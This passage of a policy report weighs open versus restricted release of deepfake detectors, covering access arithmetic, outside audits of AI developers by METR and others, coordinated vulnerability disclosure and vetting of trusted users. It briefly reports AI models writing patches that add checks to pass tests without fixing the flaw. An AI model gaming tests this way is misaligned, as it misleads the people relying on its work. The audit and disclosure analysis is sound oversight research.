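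break-even rate = old rate × n / N

This count rests on the assumption that the 450 newcomers caught no fakes before the release. It strongly favors openness, since the detector can lose nine-tenths of its power before the total falls. But if the newcomers already caught 30% of their fakes with public tools, the total before the release was 180,000, and the detector must still catch more than 36% of fakes after its release to improve on that.

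It also treats every fake as equally harmful. Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish what they call nation-shaking media, which could alter millions of lives, from the flood of ordinary content that platforms check. Suppose the first 50 institutions handle the more dangerous material, and each fake they see does w times as much harm as one seen elsewhere. The restricted tool then stops 45,000w units of harm. At a new rate r, the open tool stops r × (50,000w + 450,000), so openness wins only if

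r > 0.9w / (w + 9)

| Harm of a fake at the first 50, compared with elsewhere | Rate the open detector must exceed |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 4.7% |
| The same | 9% |
| 10 times as much | 47.4% |
| 100 times as much | 82.6% |

A detector's owner may have chosen the partners who get access for convenience. If the most harmful fakes are going to small newsrooms that the programme left out, giving more weight to more harmful fakes strengthens the case for publishing the detector.

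The formula also understates the case for openness because it assumes that every kind of fake becomes equally difficult to catch. Suppose instead that skilled forgers make 1% of the fakes at the first 50 institutions, that all of these evade the detector once it is public, and that it still catches 90% of everything else. Opening the tool then loses 450 catches a month and gains 405,000 from the newcomers. Each lost catch would have to matter 900 times as much as an ordinary one to cancel the gain. That ratio is not absurd when comparing a fake that might start a war with one meant to embarrass a classmate, but it seems high for most other comparisons.

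Wider access also produces more mistakes. If each institution checks 9,000 genuine items a month and the tool wrongly flags 1% of them, opening it to all 500 institutions raises monthly false alarms from 4,500 to 45,000, even if the detector gets no worse. A weakened detector also gives false reassurance. If it catches 20% of fakes, the 500 institutions would catch 100,000 a month, more than twice as many as under restriction, but would pass the other 400,000 as showing no sign of forgery. Under restriction, only 5,000 fakes a month were passed this way. The remaining 450,000 went unchecked, which may be safer if the people who received them knew that.

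### Two openly released tools

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that detect rule-breaking text and that anyone can download. It worked on them with ROOST, a non-profit that builds open-source tools for online safety. A platform gives the model its own written policy and a post, and the model returns a verdict and the reasoning behind it. A small forum that can't train a classifier can therefore get one by writing down its rules, and change it by rewriting them. OpenAI warned that a purpose-built classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could still do better, and that running the models on many posts takes considerable time and computing power.

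The written policy partly serves as Kerckhoffs's key, since a platform can keep its details private and revise them without retraining the model. It is a weak key, because users can guess much of the policy from the platform's public rules. A scammer can download the same model, write an approximate policy and test scams against it.

TrueMedia, a project at Georgetown University, is more open with its methods than with its service. It describes its technology as open source and its methods as inspectable, and says it reports accuracy figures, uncertainty and known limitations. Its platform combines several AI detectors to judge whether images and audio are AI-generated, and a person checks every decision a model makes. But people have to request beta access to use the platform. A forger can study the published software, but it doesn't include the human review, and TrueMedia can refuse an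 account to someone who seems to be testing fakes. Human review also limits how many items the service can handle, so a platform with millions of uploads could not use the same arrangement.

### Checking a detector without publishing it

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a detector they cannot download. The most direct method is an independent test, in which a testing body collects real and fake items of known origin, keeps them confidential, and runs the detector on them, as the organisers of the Deepfake Detection Challenge did. The detector can stay on the owner's servers, but the owner may then see the test items and could train on them, so the testers need new items for the next test.

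The test has to be large enough to support the false-alarm rate the owner advertises. If a detector raises no false alarms on n genuine items, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A clean result on 100 items is compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 3%. The tester needs about 600 genuine images without a false alarm to confirm a rate below 0.5%, which OpenAI reported for its image detector, and about 3,000 to confirm a rate below 0.1%. To show that a detector is equally reliable for each of ten languages, the tester needs that many genuine items in every language.

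Publishing error rates is easier, and any owner can do it. But the rates are hard to use without the cutoff, the date and a description of the test items. An owner who tests the detector on clean, familiar recordings will get misleadingly low error rates.

Appeals reveal errors that no test anticipated, but they are much better at correcting individual false accusations than at measuring a detector's accuracy. People appeal when a detector wrongly flags their work and they find out about it. A forger whose fake passes won't complain, so missed fakes stay hidden unless the person depicted reports them. A platform that receives 50 successful appeals can't tell from them whether it made 60 false accusations or 6,000.

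The most thorough alternative to publication is to let outsiders work inside the company. The clearest recent examples are AI developers, who adopted this approach in late 2026 to have AI models and their own safety practices checked. These arrangements show what happens when outsiders have to report on secret evidence they have seen, although they do not concern detectors for public use.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. METR publishes its own results, which Anthropic cannot veto, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can, however, require redactions within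 predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them. The terms were stricter for an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto it entirely but made no redactions.

The new terms were soon tested when METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had affected the supporting evidence, and include a table of what it could and could not discuss. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland,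 declined in a letter dated December 4 to give it the unredacted report. White described the missing material as "highly commercially sensitive" and liable to speed up other developers, and conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". This reason is much closer to Swire's competitive motive than to a fear of attackers.

An assessor can reduce the problem by judging the redactions too. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, and assessed how much Anthropic had redacted and the reasons it gave. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic alone.

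OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms vary, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report's content, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will list the access requests OpenAI declined. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

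Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask Apollo Research to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This is a useful protection, but Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the access too narrow and pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

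Some of these terms would suit detectors well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they are published. The same delay makes sense for a blind spot that forgers could exploit. The ban on reporting about internal-only models would be a bad term to copy. A platform's private detector is an internal-only tool, so the ban would keep the public from learning anything about the detectors it is least able to examine in other ways.

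A detector should also be easier to audit confidentially than an AI company's research. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that safety standards cannot develop if people must rely on opaque judgement. Measuring a detector is more routine. An assessor can run it on items of known origin and publish the error rate for each kind of material without revealing which traces it looks for. The assessor still has to use judgement, mostly in choosing the items, but can describe those items openly.

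Such results apply only to the version and cutoff that the assessor tested. If the owner retrains the detector every month to stay ahead of forgers, each update makes the previous error rates out of date. A resident assessor can repeat the test after every update, but an outside laboratory with a yearly contract cannot.

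## Can a detector be released on a schedule, as software flaws are?

Secrecy does less harm to outsiders if it ends on a known date, as it usually does in the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. Repair makes it safe to publish a software flaw, because an intruder gains little from reading about a flaw that users have already patched. No repair makes a detector safe to publish, and a forger can learn as much from it after an embargo as before. Much of the procedure is still useful for detectors, but the owner has to decide what should take the place of the repair.

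### From private report to publication

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 sets out how software makers should receive reports of flaws and publish advisories about them. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how they should investigate and fix the flaws in between. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) also covers the people who find flaws and the coordinators who help them.

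Suppose a researcher finds that a malicious image can take over a computer when opened in a certain picture viewer. The researcher privately sends the viewer's maker a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, includes the publication deadline in this first report.

The maker then tries to confirm the flaw. If the maker decides not to fix it, Project Zero publishes the details without waiting for the deadline and adds its own assessment of the maker's response, so a careless dismissal soon becomes public.

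If the maker accepts the report, it writes and tests a patch, often with the finder's help. Project Zero has several times found that a first patch was incomplete or introduced another flaw. The maker releases the finished patch with an advisory, and the finder publishes the technical details then or somewhat later. Even without those details, attackers can learn a lot about the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

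A researcher who gets no reply from a software maker can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which tries to contact the maker, helps develop and test patches if necessary, and helps warn other companies whose products contain the faulty code. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes the flaw 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. It may change the date if attackers are already using the flaw or if the repair requires a change to a technical standard.

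Project Zero allows more time but makes fewer exceptions. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, last revised on November 13, 2026, the team publishes 90 days after its report even if the maker has no patch. The limit is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Project Zero has made exceptions on five occasions in 12 years and lists them publicly.

Under the previous rule, if a maker released its patch by the deadline, publication came 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. A patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77, and a patch on day 89 meant publication on day 119. Publication now comes on day 90 in both cases, so users have 13 more days to install the early patch and 29 fewer to install the late one.

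### Embargoes with many makers

One flaw can affect dozens of companies that use the same code. They try to release their patches together, because attackers can use the first patch to work out how to attack the other companies' customers. A company that finishes early may want to release its patch at once. CERT/CC sees no single right answer, since waiting leaves that company's customers vulnerable and going ahead endangers the customers of slower companies.

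CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* recommends that participants accept the shortest proposed embargo, then consider the later dates as possible revisions. This gives them an agreed date while they argue, and a slow maker has to persuade the others to give it more time. If a coordinator can't trust a maker to cooperate, it may decide not to warn that maker, according to CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization*.

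CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely as more parties join and as the embargo gets longer. These two effects multiply. If each of n parties has a chance q of leaking in any week, and their leaks are independent, then over w weeks

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)^(nw)

If each party has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking each week, the chance of a leak over a 13-week embargo is 12% with ten parties and 73% with a hundred. Cutting the embargo to four weeks lowers the risk with a hundred parties to 33%. This helps explain why CERT/CC suggests considering shorter embargoes when many makers are involved, even though they may need more time to coordinate their repairs.

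An embargo can also fail without anyone leaking a document. Project Zero reported Meltdown and Spectre, design flaws in most modern processors, to chip makers in June 2017. The companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018. But the repairs required changes to operating systems, and Linux developers work in public. Outsiders noticed an unusually urgent rewrite of how Linux protects its memory and guessed that a processor flaw was the reason. The Register, a technology news site, reported the flaw on January 2, and Google and the chip makers published the next day, six days early. By then the embargo had lasted 216 days, because Project Zero had granted an extension, which it rarely does.

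Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other organisations that a flaw affects, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. An owner that lends a detector to dozens of newsrooms faces the same problems with leaks and inconsistent decisions, usually for much longer than Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline.

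### Why a deadline speeds repair

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body, such as CERT/CC, that decides how long to keep a flaw confidential, and a software maker that decides when to release a patch. The maker minimises the cost of the patch plus the part of its customers' losses that eventually falls on it, for example through lost sales. The public body minimises the cost of the patch plus all of the customers' losses. Because the maker ignores some of those losses, it usually patches later than would be best for society. The public body can counter this by shortening the confidential period.

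A stripped-down version shows how this works. Suppose that a repair on day t costs the maker K/t, because haste is expensive, and that attacks on the secret flaw cost users an amount a per day. The maker bears a share s of the users' losses. Then

maker's cost = K/t + s × a × t

society's cost = K/t + a × t

Society's cost is lowest when t = √(K/a), and the maker's cost is lowest when t = √(K/(s × a)). A maker that bears one-ninth of the losses (s = 1/9) therefore takes three times as long as would be best for society. If that best day is day 40, the maker will choose day 120.

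Now suppose that publishing an unrepaired flaw makes attacks 16 times as costly per day. Once the deadline has passed, the maker's own costs also mount much faster:

| Deadline | Day of repair | Harm to users, in days of attacks on a secret flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 |
| Day 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Day 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Day 10 | 30 | 330 |

With a deadline anywhere from day 30 to day 120, the maker finishes the repair exactly on time. It won't finish before day 30 under any deadline, because working faster would cost it more than it would save. A 10-day deadline therefore leaves users with a public, unrepaired flaw for 20 days, which harms them more than having no deadline.

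The threat to publish a flaw works only if the software's maker believes it. A maker that expects an extension whenever it asks will go back to fixing flaws on day 120. This is one reason for Project Zero to keep exceptions rare and public.

Project Zero's experience fits the theory reasonably well. Its researchers had let makers set the date for more than a decade, and many repairs took over six months. Under the 90-day rule, makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws by the deadline as of July 2025. Of the 1,927 flaws reported after the team introduced a 14-day grace period, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, so some were clearly working to the deadline. But Project Zero had no comparison group, and it acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from delaying other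 repairs.

### Flaws found by AI

Older deadlines were based on the assumption that other people were unlikely to find the same flaw within a few months. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that this is no longer true, because a flaw that one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a given flaw, or 14% over 90 days. If AI raises the monthly chance to 30%, the 90-day chance rises to 66%, and a 30-day deadline would reduce it to 30%.

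Anthropic is therefore cutting its deadline from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports sent on or after January 1, 2027. Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details (*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*). *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that Project Zero dropped this pause because attackers using language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the pause creates a false sense of secrecy. The pause may still protect users from attackers who don't analyse patches.

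Makers told Project Zero that an immediate cut to the deadline would expose flaws they had no time to fix, and that some might stop trying to meet it. The simple model above shows why this could happen. If rediscovery makes a secret flaw do four times as much harm per day and nothing else changes, the best day for a repair moves from day 40 to day 20. But the maker still won't finish before day 30, so a 20-day deadline would expose users for 10 days without speeding up the repair. Shorter deadlines work best if repairs also become cheaper, or if makers bear more of the cost of delay.

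AI may make repairs cheaper, but so far it has helped more with finding flaws than with fixing them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate, often closing only some of the routes or adding checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. Results from six deliberately difficult flaws are weak evidence about routine repairs, and the researchers began the work in May 2026, before the release of stronger models.

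Meanwhile, reports of unfixed software flaws are accumulating. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, partly through Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a count of the ledger's entries by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. As of November 2, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers and had yet to report 193 more.

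The number of repairs is uncertain. Anthropic (2026) gave a total of 629 patched flaws on the same date, out of 5,087 reported. The two counts of reported flaws nearly agree, so the repair totals differ mostly because of which flaws count as repaired. By either count, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in eight of the reported flaws.

That share makes the maintainers look slower than they were. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries appeared after September 8, which probably left many maintainers less than eight weeks to respond. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Still, Anthropic marked only 15 more flaws as fixed during those eight weeks, which is very few even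 if the ledger lags behind the repairs.

The shortage of human labour begins before anyone writes a patch. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes this checking as the bottleneck. The company has begun sending findings straight to maintainers, some of whom asked for them unchecked, and 3,225 of its 5,087 reports had gone out this way.

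This shifts confirmation to people who may have even less time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided. One project can't establish an error rate for all 3,225 reports, but it shows how much worse a finding tool can look to its users when nobody filters the results.

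In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had missed its own deadline for publishing some serious flaws, which was 90 days after it reported them. It gave the software's maintainers 30 more days. This leniency made sense for volunteers facing a large number of reports, but it gives maintainers less reason to believe the new limit.

### What could end a detector's embargo?

Publishing a software flaw after it has been patched endangers only the users who haven't installed the patch, and their number falls over time. The danger from publishing a detector grows as people build evasion tools, and it affects everyone who relies on the detector. If an owner wants to publish eventually, it can wait for one of several events, but none of them protects users as well as a patch does.

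A detector's owner could publish it once its users have switched to a new one. This works only if forgers can't use the old detector to beat the new one, and in the *RAID* experiments, attacks often carried over between detectors with similar designs. The owner can check by altering a batch of fakes until the old detector passes all of them, then running the new one on the same batch. If the new detector catches 85% of them, compared with 90% of ordinary fakes, publishing the old one does little harm. If it catches only 30%, forgers could use the old detector to get most of their fakes past the new one.

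An owner that keeps passing this test could publish the previous version each time. A newsroom without access would then regularly get a tool, though an outdated one. The arrangement becomes hard to sustain if every new version has to look for different traces, since there may not be many kinds to find.

**The targeted generator is retired.** This condition suits a detector built for a single image generator, such as OpenAI's detector for DALL·E 3. Once a company switches a generator off, people can't make new pictures with it, but the old ones keep circulating, and courts and archives may need to identify them for years. A forger could use the published detector to alter an old picture until it escapes detection, but not to plan a new campaign with the same generator. The owner should also test the detector on the company's next generator, because it is still useful if it catches those pictures.

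Retirement is a poor end point for generators that anyone can download. Their makers can stop supporting them, but can't recall the copies.

Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw immediately if somebody else has made them public, since further secrecy would protect nobody. The same reasoning supports releasing a detector immediately if a research paper describes the traces it looks for, or if criminals sell a tool that removes them. A fall in the number of fakes caught is weaker evidence that adversaries know the method, because a new generator could cause the same fall.

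CERT/CC lists active exploitation as a reason to publish a software flaw early, partly because users who know about the flaw can protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected program. Users of a detector that someone has learned to evade also need a warning, but the warning doesn't have to include the detector. If only one skilled group can evade the detector, publishing its weights would give everyone else that ability.

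**A fixed date arrives.** Of these end points, only a date needs no judgement about whether it has been reached. Project Zero now prefers dates for this reason. It used to negotiate with makers over whether a flaw counted as fixed, sometimes exchanging several messages about one report, and this was becoming unmanageable as AI increased the number of reports. Owners and excluded newsrooms could argue just as long about whether a successor is ready.

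A fixed publication date gives a detector's owner a reason to have a replacement ready by then, but it does not make publication safer. The date is also easier to move than the deadline for a software flaw. An outside finder sets that deadline and the software's maker has to do the repair, whereas a detector's owner sets its own date and can postpone it whenever publication looks inconvenient. To make the date credible, the owner could write it into contracts with recipients, or give a copy of the detector to an independent body that will publish it on the day.

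Promising unconditionally to publish a detector on a set date would be reckless if there is no replacement for it. Under a better rule, the owner would publish on that date unless an independent assessor agreed that the likely harm justified a delay, and would announce the reason and a new date each time. The owner could publish early if the method became common knowledge. Evidence from software supports keeping extensions rare and public, but the assessor's role is untested for detectors.

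Tools that find software flaws are a partial exception, because repairs can make their publication safer. If defenders use such a tool first and fix everything it finds, an attacker who gets it later will find little of use in the same programs. Replacing the tool with a newer one would not make the old one safer to publish, since it could still find any flaw that nobody had repaired. But repairs have to catch up with discoveries. In the eight weeks to November 2, Anthropic's models added 11,813 candidate flaws to its list, far more than anyone checked or fixed. At that pace, the publication date keeps moving back, and attackers with comparable tools may find the flaws before the embargo ends.

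### Separate dates for the tool, its findings and its weaknesses

A detector's owner can publish its findings before releasing the detector, and should usually be ready to, because the findings tend to become urgent long before the detector is safe to release. A newspaper that confirms a video of a candidate is fake should report it before the election, even if it never releases the software. The owner of a tool that finds a software flaw should disclose the flaw according to the maker's deadline, whatever the plans for the tool.

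Researchers can also announce that a finding exists before they release its details. Willis (2025) announced that, about a week after reporting a flaw, Project Zero would say publicly that it had done so. The notice includes the maker, the product and the date. This helps the companies that will have to install the repair and gives an attacker very little information. A detector's owner could similarly announce that it has a tool for a certain generator and when it expects to release it. Such a notice would be a mistake if the owner were using the detector to watch a propaganda campaign whose operators didn't know they had been caught.

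A detector's weaknesses fit the software procedure best, because the owner can often repair them. Suppose a researcher finds that a detector passes any fake that someone has filmed from a screen. The researcher reports this privately, and the owner confirms it with new recordings. The owner then retrains the detector, checks that false alarms haven't risen, and updates every copy it controls. The researcher publishes after a set period, such as 45 days. Until then, the owner can warn approved users not to trust a clean result on such recordings. A public warning would help more people, but it would also tell forgers everything they need to evade the detector.

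The deadline still matters if retraining fails, because users unaware of the weakness will keep trusting the detector's results, and forgers may discover the weakness independently. CERT/CC advises people who find software flaws that they need not wait indefinitely for a developer who is making no progress. The researcher could first publish how often the detector misses fakes of this kind, then release the method if the owner keeps advertising the tool without a warning.

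Some weaknesses have no obvious owner. CERT/CC once issued a notice that slightly altered inputs can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. It could not tell whom to contact, because the inventors of the method had no control over the products that used it and nobody had a list of those products. A blind spot shared by detectors built on the same public model would raise the same problem, and it would be worse if owners kept their detectors secret. Those owners could register privately with a coordinator, which could then warn them without telling the public what their detectors are built on.

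Secret reports also make it hard to tell how long an owner has known about a problem. Anthropic's ledger partly solves this by publishing a hash of each flaw's details while they are still confidential. When the company releases the details, anyone can compute the hash again and check that the text hasn't changed. A detector's owner could do the same with each reported weakness, adding a long random string to the text before hashing it so that nobody could use the hash to confirm a guess. Outsiders could then see how many weaknesses were waiting for repair and for how long, though they couldn't see any that the owner had left off the list.

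## Who should count as a trusted institution, and who should decide?

If the owner of a detector can't find a safe date to publish it, they have to keep choosing who may use it. In 2021 the Partnership on AI and WITNESS brought together roughly 50 organisations from civil society, universities and industry to discuss how to make that choice. Stray and colleagues reduced it to three questions: who gets access, what access they get, and how they are chosen. They described the question of who decides as complex and global, and left it to further workshops.

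Who should count as trusted depends partly on the type of access. A tool's owner can suspend an account but can't recall a copy of the weights, so it can be fairly generous with access to a service that limits queries but should be much stricter about handing over the software.

### Tests of trust

Nobody can measure trustworthiness directly, so owners rely on substitutes. Each of them lets in some of the wrong people and keeps out some of the right ones:

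| Test | What it measures | Whom it wrongly admits | Whom it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional role | Whether someone does the kind of work the tool is for | A propagandist at a state broadcaster | A volunteer who documents police violence |
| Legal mandate | Whether the law gives an institution the task | A police force that hunts dissidents | Most newspapers and charities |
| Security practice | Whether the recipient can protect the tool | A well-run company with bad intentions | A small newsroom with no technical staff |
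| Need | How much harm the tool could prevent in these hands | Anyone who writes a convincing application | A group that can't document the threats it faces |
| Record of use | How the recipient has behaved so far | A patient adversary | Every newcomer |
| Nationality | Which government can punish the recipient | A hostile user with a local front company | A reporter in a country under sanctions |

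Unlike the other tests, need measures the benefit of admitting an applicant and gives little information about the risk. It is most useful when a programme has few places and has to rank applicants who have already passed the other tests.

A record of use is probably the best evidence of the six, but applicants can only build one after they have been given access. An owner can therefore start newcomers with a small query limit and raise it if nothing suspicious happens.

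Vetting has error rates, just as a detector does. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply, ten are fronts for forgers, and a vetting test stops 90% of fronts but also rejects 20% of honest applicants. The test admits 792 honest organisations, and there is a 65% chance that at least one front gets in. If applicants must also pass a second, independent test with the same error rates, that chance drops to 10%, but only 634 honest organisations remain. A third such test cuts the chance to 1% and leaves 507.

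Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on what a single front organization could do with access. If it could copy the weights, turning away several hundred honest applicants might be justified. If it could make only 100 queries before the owner noticed, one test may be enough. Real tests are also less independent than assumed here. A forger who sets up a convincing fake news site may pass the tests of both role and need, while a poor newsroom may fail several tests because it lacks money.

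### Criteria in use

Google decides who can use its SynthID Detector mainly by professional role. The detector is a web portal that looks for SynthID, the watermark Google puts in AI-generated content. Kohli (2025), in *SynthID Detector*, announced the portal with a waitlist for journalists, media professionals and researchers. Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* requires applicants to be active journalists or verification professionals and to use a corporate email address linked to a Google Account. Google uses the address to confirm that they work as journalists, and says it requires the linked account for security.

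An email address is easy to check, but it shows who provides the account, not what work the holder does. Propagandists and accountants at a state broadcaster have one, while many freelancers don't. Applicants may describe themselves on the form as freelance or independent, but they must also confirm that their address belongs to a news or verification organisation. Freelancers seem unable to get access unless a client is willing to give them an address.

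Google also warns that it may be unable to support institutions in some places for legal reasons, but doesn't say which places. It aims to reply within a few weeks to the applicants it selects. It apologises in advance to the others, but doesn't offer them reasons or an appeal. Being turned away matters less because Google directs people who don't qualify to the SynthID check in its Gemini app.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks fact-checkers who want its AI tools whether they are verified signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which holds its members to a common code. It also asks all applicants which countries and languages they work in and what they would use the tools for. A small outlet can answer these questions as well as a large one, but reading the answers would take a lot of staff time with thousands of applicants.

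Microsoft offers access to PhotoDNA, its perceptual hashing tool for finding known images of child sexual abuse, in several ways. Microsoft says organisations can use an online version free of charge if a third-party vetting service approves them, but its terms of service leave access to the company's "sole discretion". The terms also let Microsoft audit how customers use the service, which gives it evidence to judge them by. Police forces can get PhotoDNA inside the forensic software they already use, or ask Microsoft for a licence to run it themselves.

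Companies can also apply for a free PhotoDNA sublicence from the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child abuse online, whether or not they are members. One route is Pathways, the group's free support programme, but it is open only to companies that host user content or give access to it, so vendors that manage no user content can't join. A firm that sells moderation software to fifty small forums might therefore have to get PhotoDNA another way, even if it could protect more children than any one of its customers.

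PhotoDNA, like any hash matching, misses new images. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a detector for them. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that the tool is free for approved organisations. These organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives such reports.

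This condition tests the ability to act on an alarm, which is missing from the table. It makes sense for this detector, because an alarm does little for a child if nobody checks the image and reports it, and a false alarm can harm an innocent user. It could also have shut out most small platforms, which rarely have the staff or software to do this. ROOST's free program Coop provides the review queue and the reporting link, so a small forum can now meet the condition without buying anything, though it still needs a person who is prepared to look at the images.

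A refusal from OpenAI matters more than one from Google. OpenAI's documentation tells developers not to send suspected abuse images to its free general moderation model, whose category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists alternatives from Google and from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit. But Thorn also requires an application for its classifier, and its terms let it use all the information in approved applications. An organisation applying to several owners may have to reveal a lot about itself each time.

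### Four possible deciders

The developers above mostly decide for themselves whom to admit, and there is a good case for letting them. A developer knows how an adversary could exploit its tool, can watch the queries, and can close an account within minutes. It also suffers if the tool leaks and stops working.

The main objection to letting a developer decide is that it has other interests in the choice. Applicants may be its customers, rivals or critics. When Google previewed a SynthID detection service for software developers, it chose what InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) calls trusted partners, including Shutterstock, Snap and Canva. Google wanted their feedback, and large image businesses are sensible testers, but they may not be among those who need a detector most. Anthropic likewise chose its own launch partners for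 Claude Mythos Preview.

**A government** can check criminal records and may know which organisations are fronts for foreign propaganda. It can prosecute a recipient who passes the tool on, while a company can only close the account or sue. In a democracy, an applicant can challenge an official decision in court. However, many of the videos journalists need to check show politicians, soldiers or police, and a ministry that controls the list of users could keep a detector from a newspaper investigating it. Governments also have little reason to spend money vetting newsrooms abroad, even those that need the tool more than domestic ones do.

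An independent board would have no customers to please or officials to protect, and could include people from countries that use detectors but don't build them. But it would need the developer to explain the tool, someone to pay its costs, and someone to appoint its members, and any of them could influence its decisions. It may also be slow. WITNESS mentions technology-policy researcher Aviv Ovadya's proposal for an International Media Authenticity Council, but as a possible source of expert judgement on difficult cases, not as a body that would grant access. Microsoft's outside vetting service separates part of the decision from the developer, though Microsoft still decides who gets access.

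The last option is to let civil-society hubs vet their own networks. Stray and colleagues suggested that First Draft, an organisation that worked on online misinformation, could vet and train journalists. Participants in WITNESS's focus groups also named the IFCN, WITNESS and Abraji, the Brazilian association of investigative journalists. Abraji is much more likely than a company in California to know whether a reporter in northern Brazil is genuine, and it could vouch for a freelancer without a corporate address.

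Hubs tend to favour people they already know. The focus groups warned against assuming that the public trusts a country's dominant media houses, because some have ties to government or business. An owner that picks the most famous newspaper as its hub may be letting the people local activists trust least decide who gets access.

An owner can make hubs more careful by threatening to cut them off if their members misuse the detector. The simplest rule, suspending a hub after any serious breach, mostly penalizes hubs for having many members. If each member has an independent 0.5% chance of a breach in a year, a hub with 20 members has a 10% chance of losing access, and one with 200 members has a 63% chance. Hubs would respond by staying small and admitting only safe, well-known members. It would be better to suspend the offending member immediately, and the hub only if its breach rate is unusually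 high or it concealed a breach.

Several parties could share these decisions. The developer could set the security conditions and suspend accounts in an emergency, hubs could choose the members, and a small board could hear appeals. This would require more resources than leaving everything to the developer, so it makes most sense for detectors that many outsiders depend on. For a tool with a dozen users, it is probably enough for the developer to make the decisions and explain them.

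### Myanmar and unequal access

In March 2021, after the military coup in Myanmar, a video appeared in which a detained politician claimed to have given gold and cash to Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's deposed leader. The politician's face and voice seemed distorted, and many people suspected a deepfake. Some ran the video through an online detector, which gave a confidence score of more than 90% that it was fake, but WITNESS believes it probably wasn't.

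The people who ran the test didn't know how such detectors work or when they fail, and they had no expert to ask. A score of 90% also doesn't mean a 90% chance of a fake. Even a correct result wouldn't have shown whether the accusation was true, since a real video can show a prisoner making a false statement under pressure.

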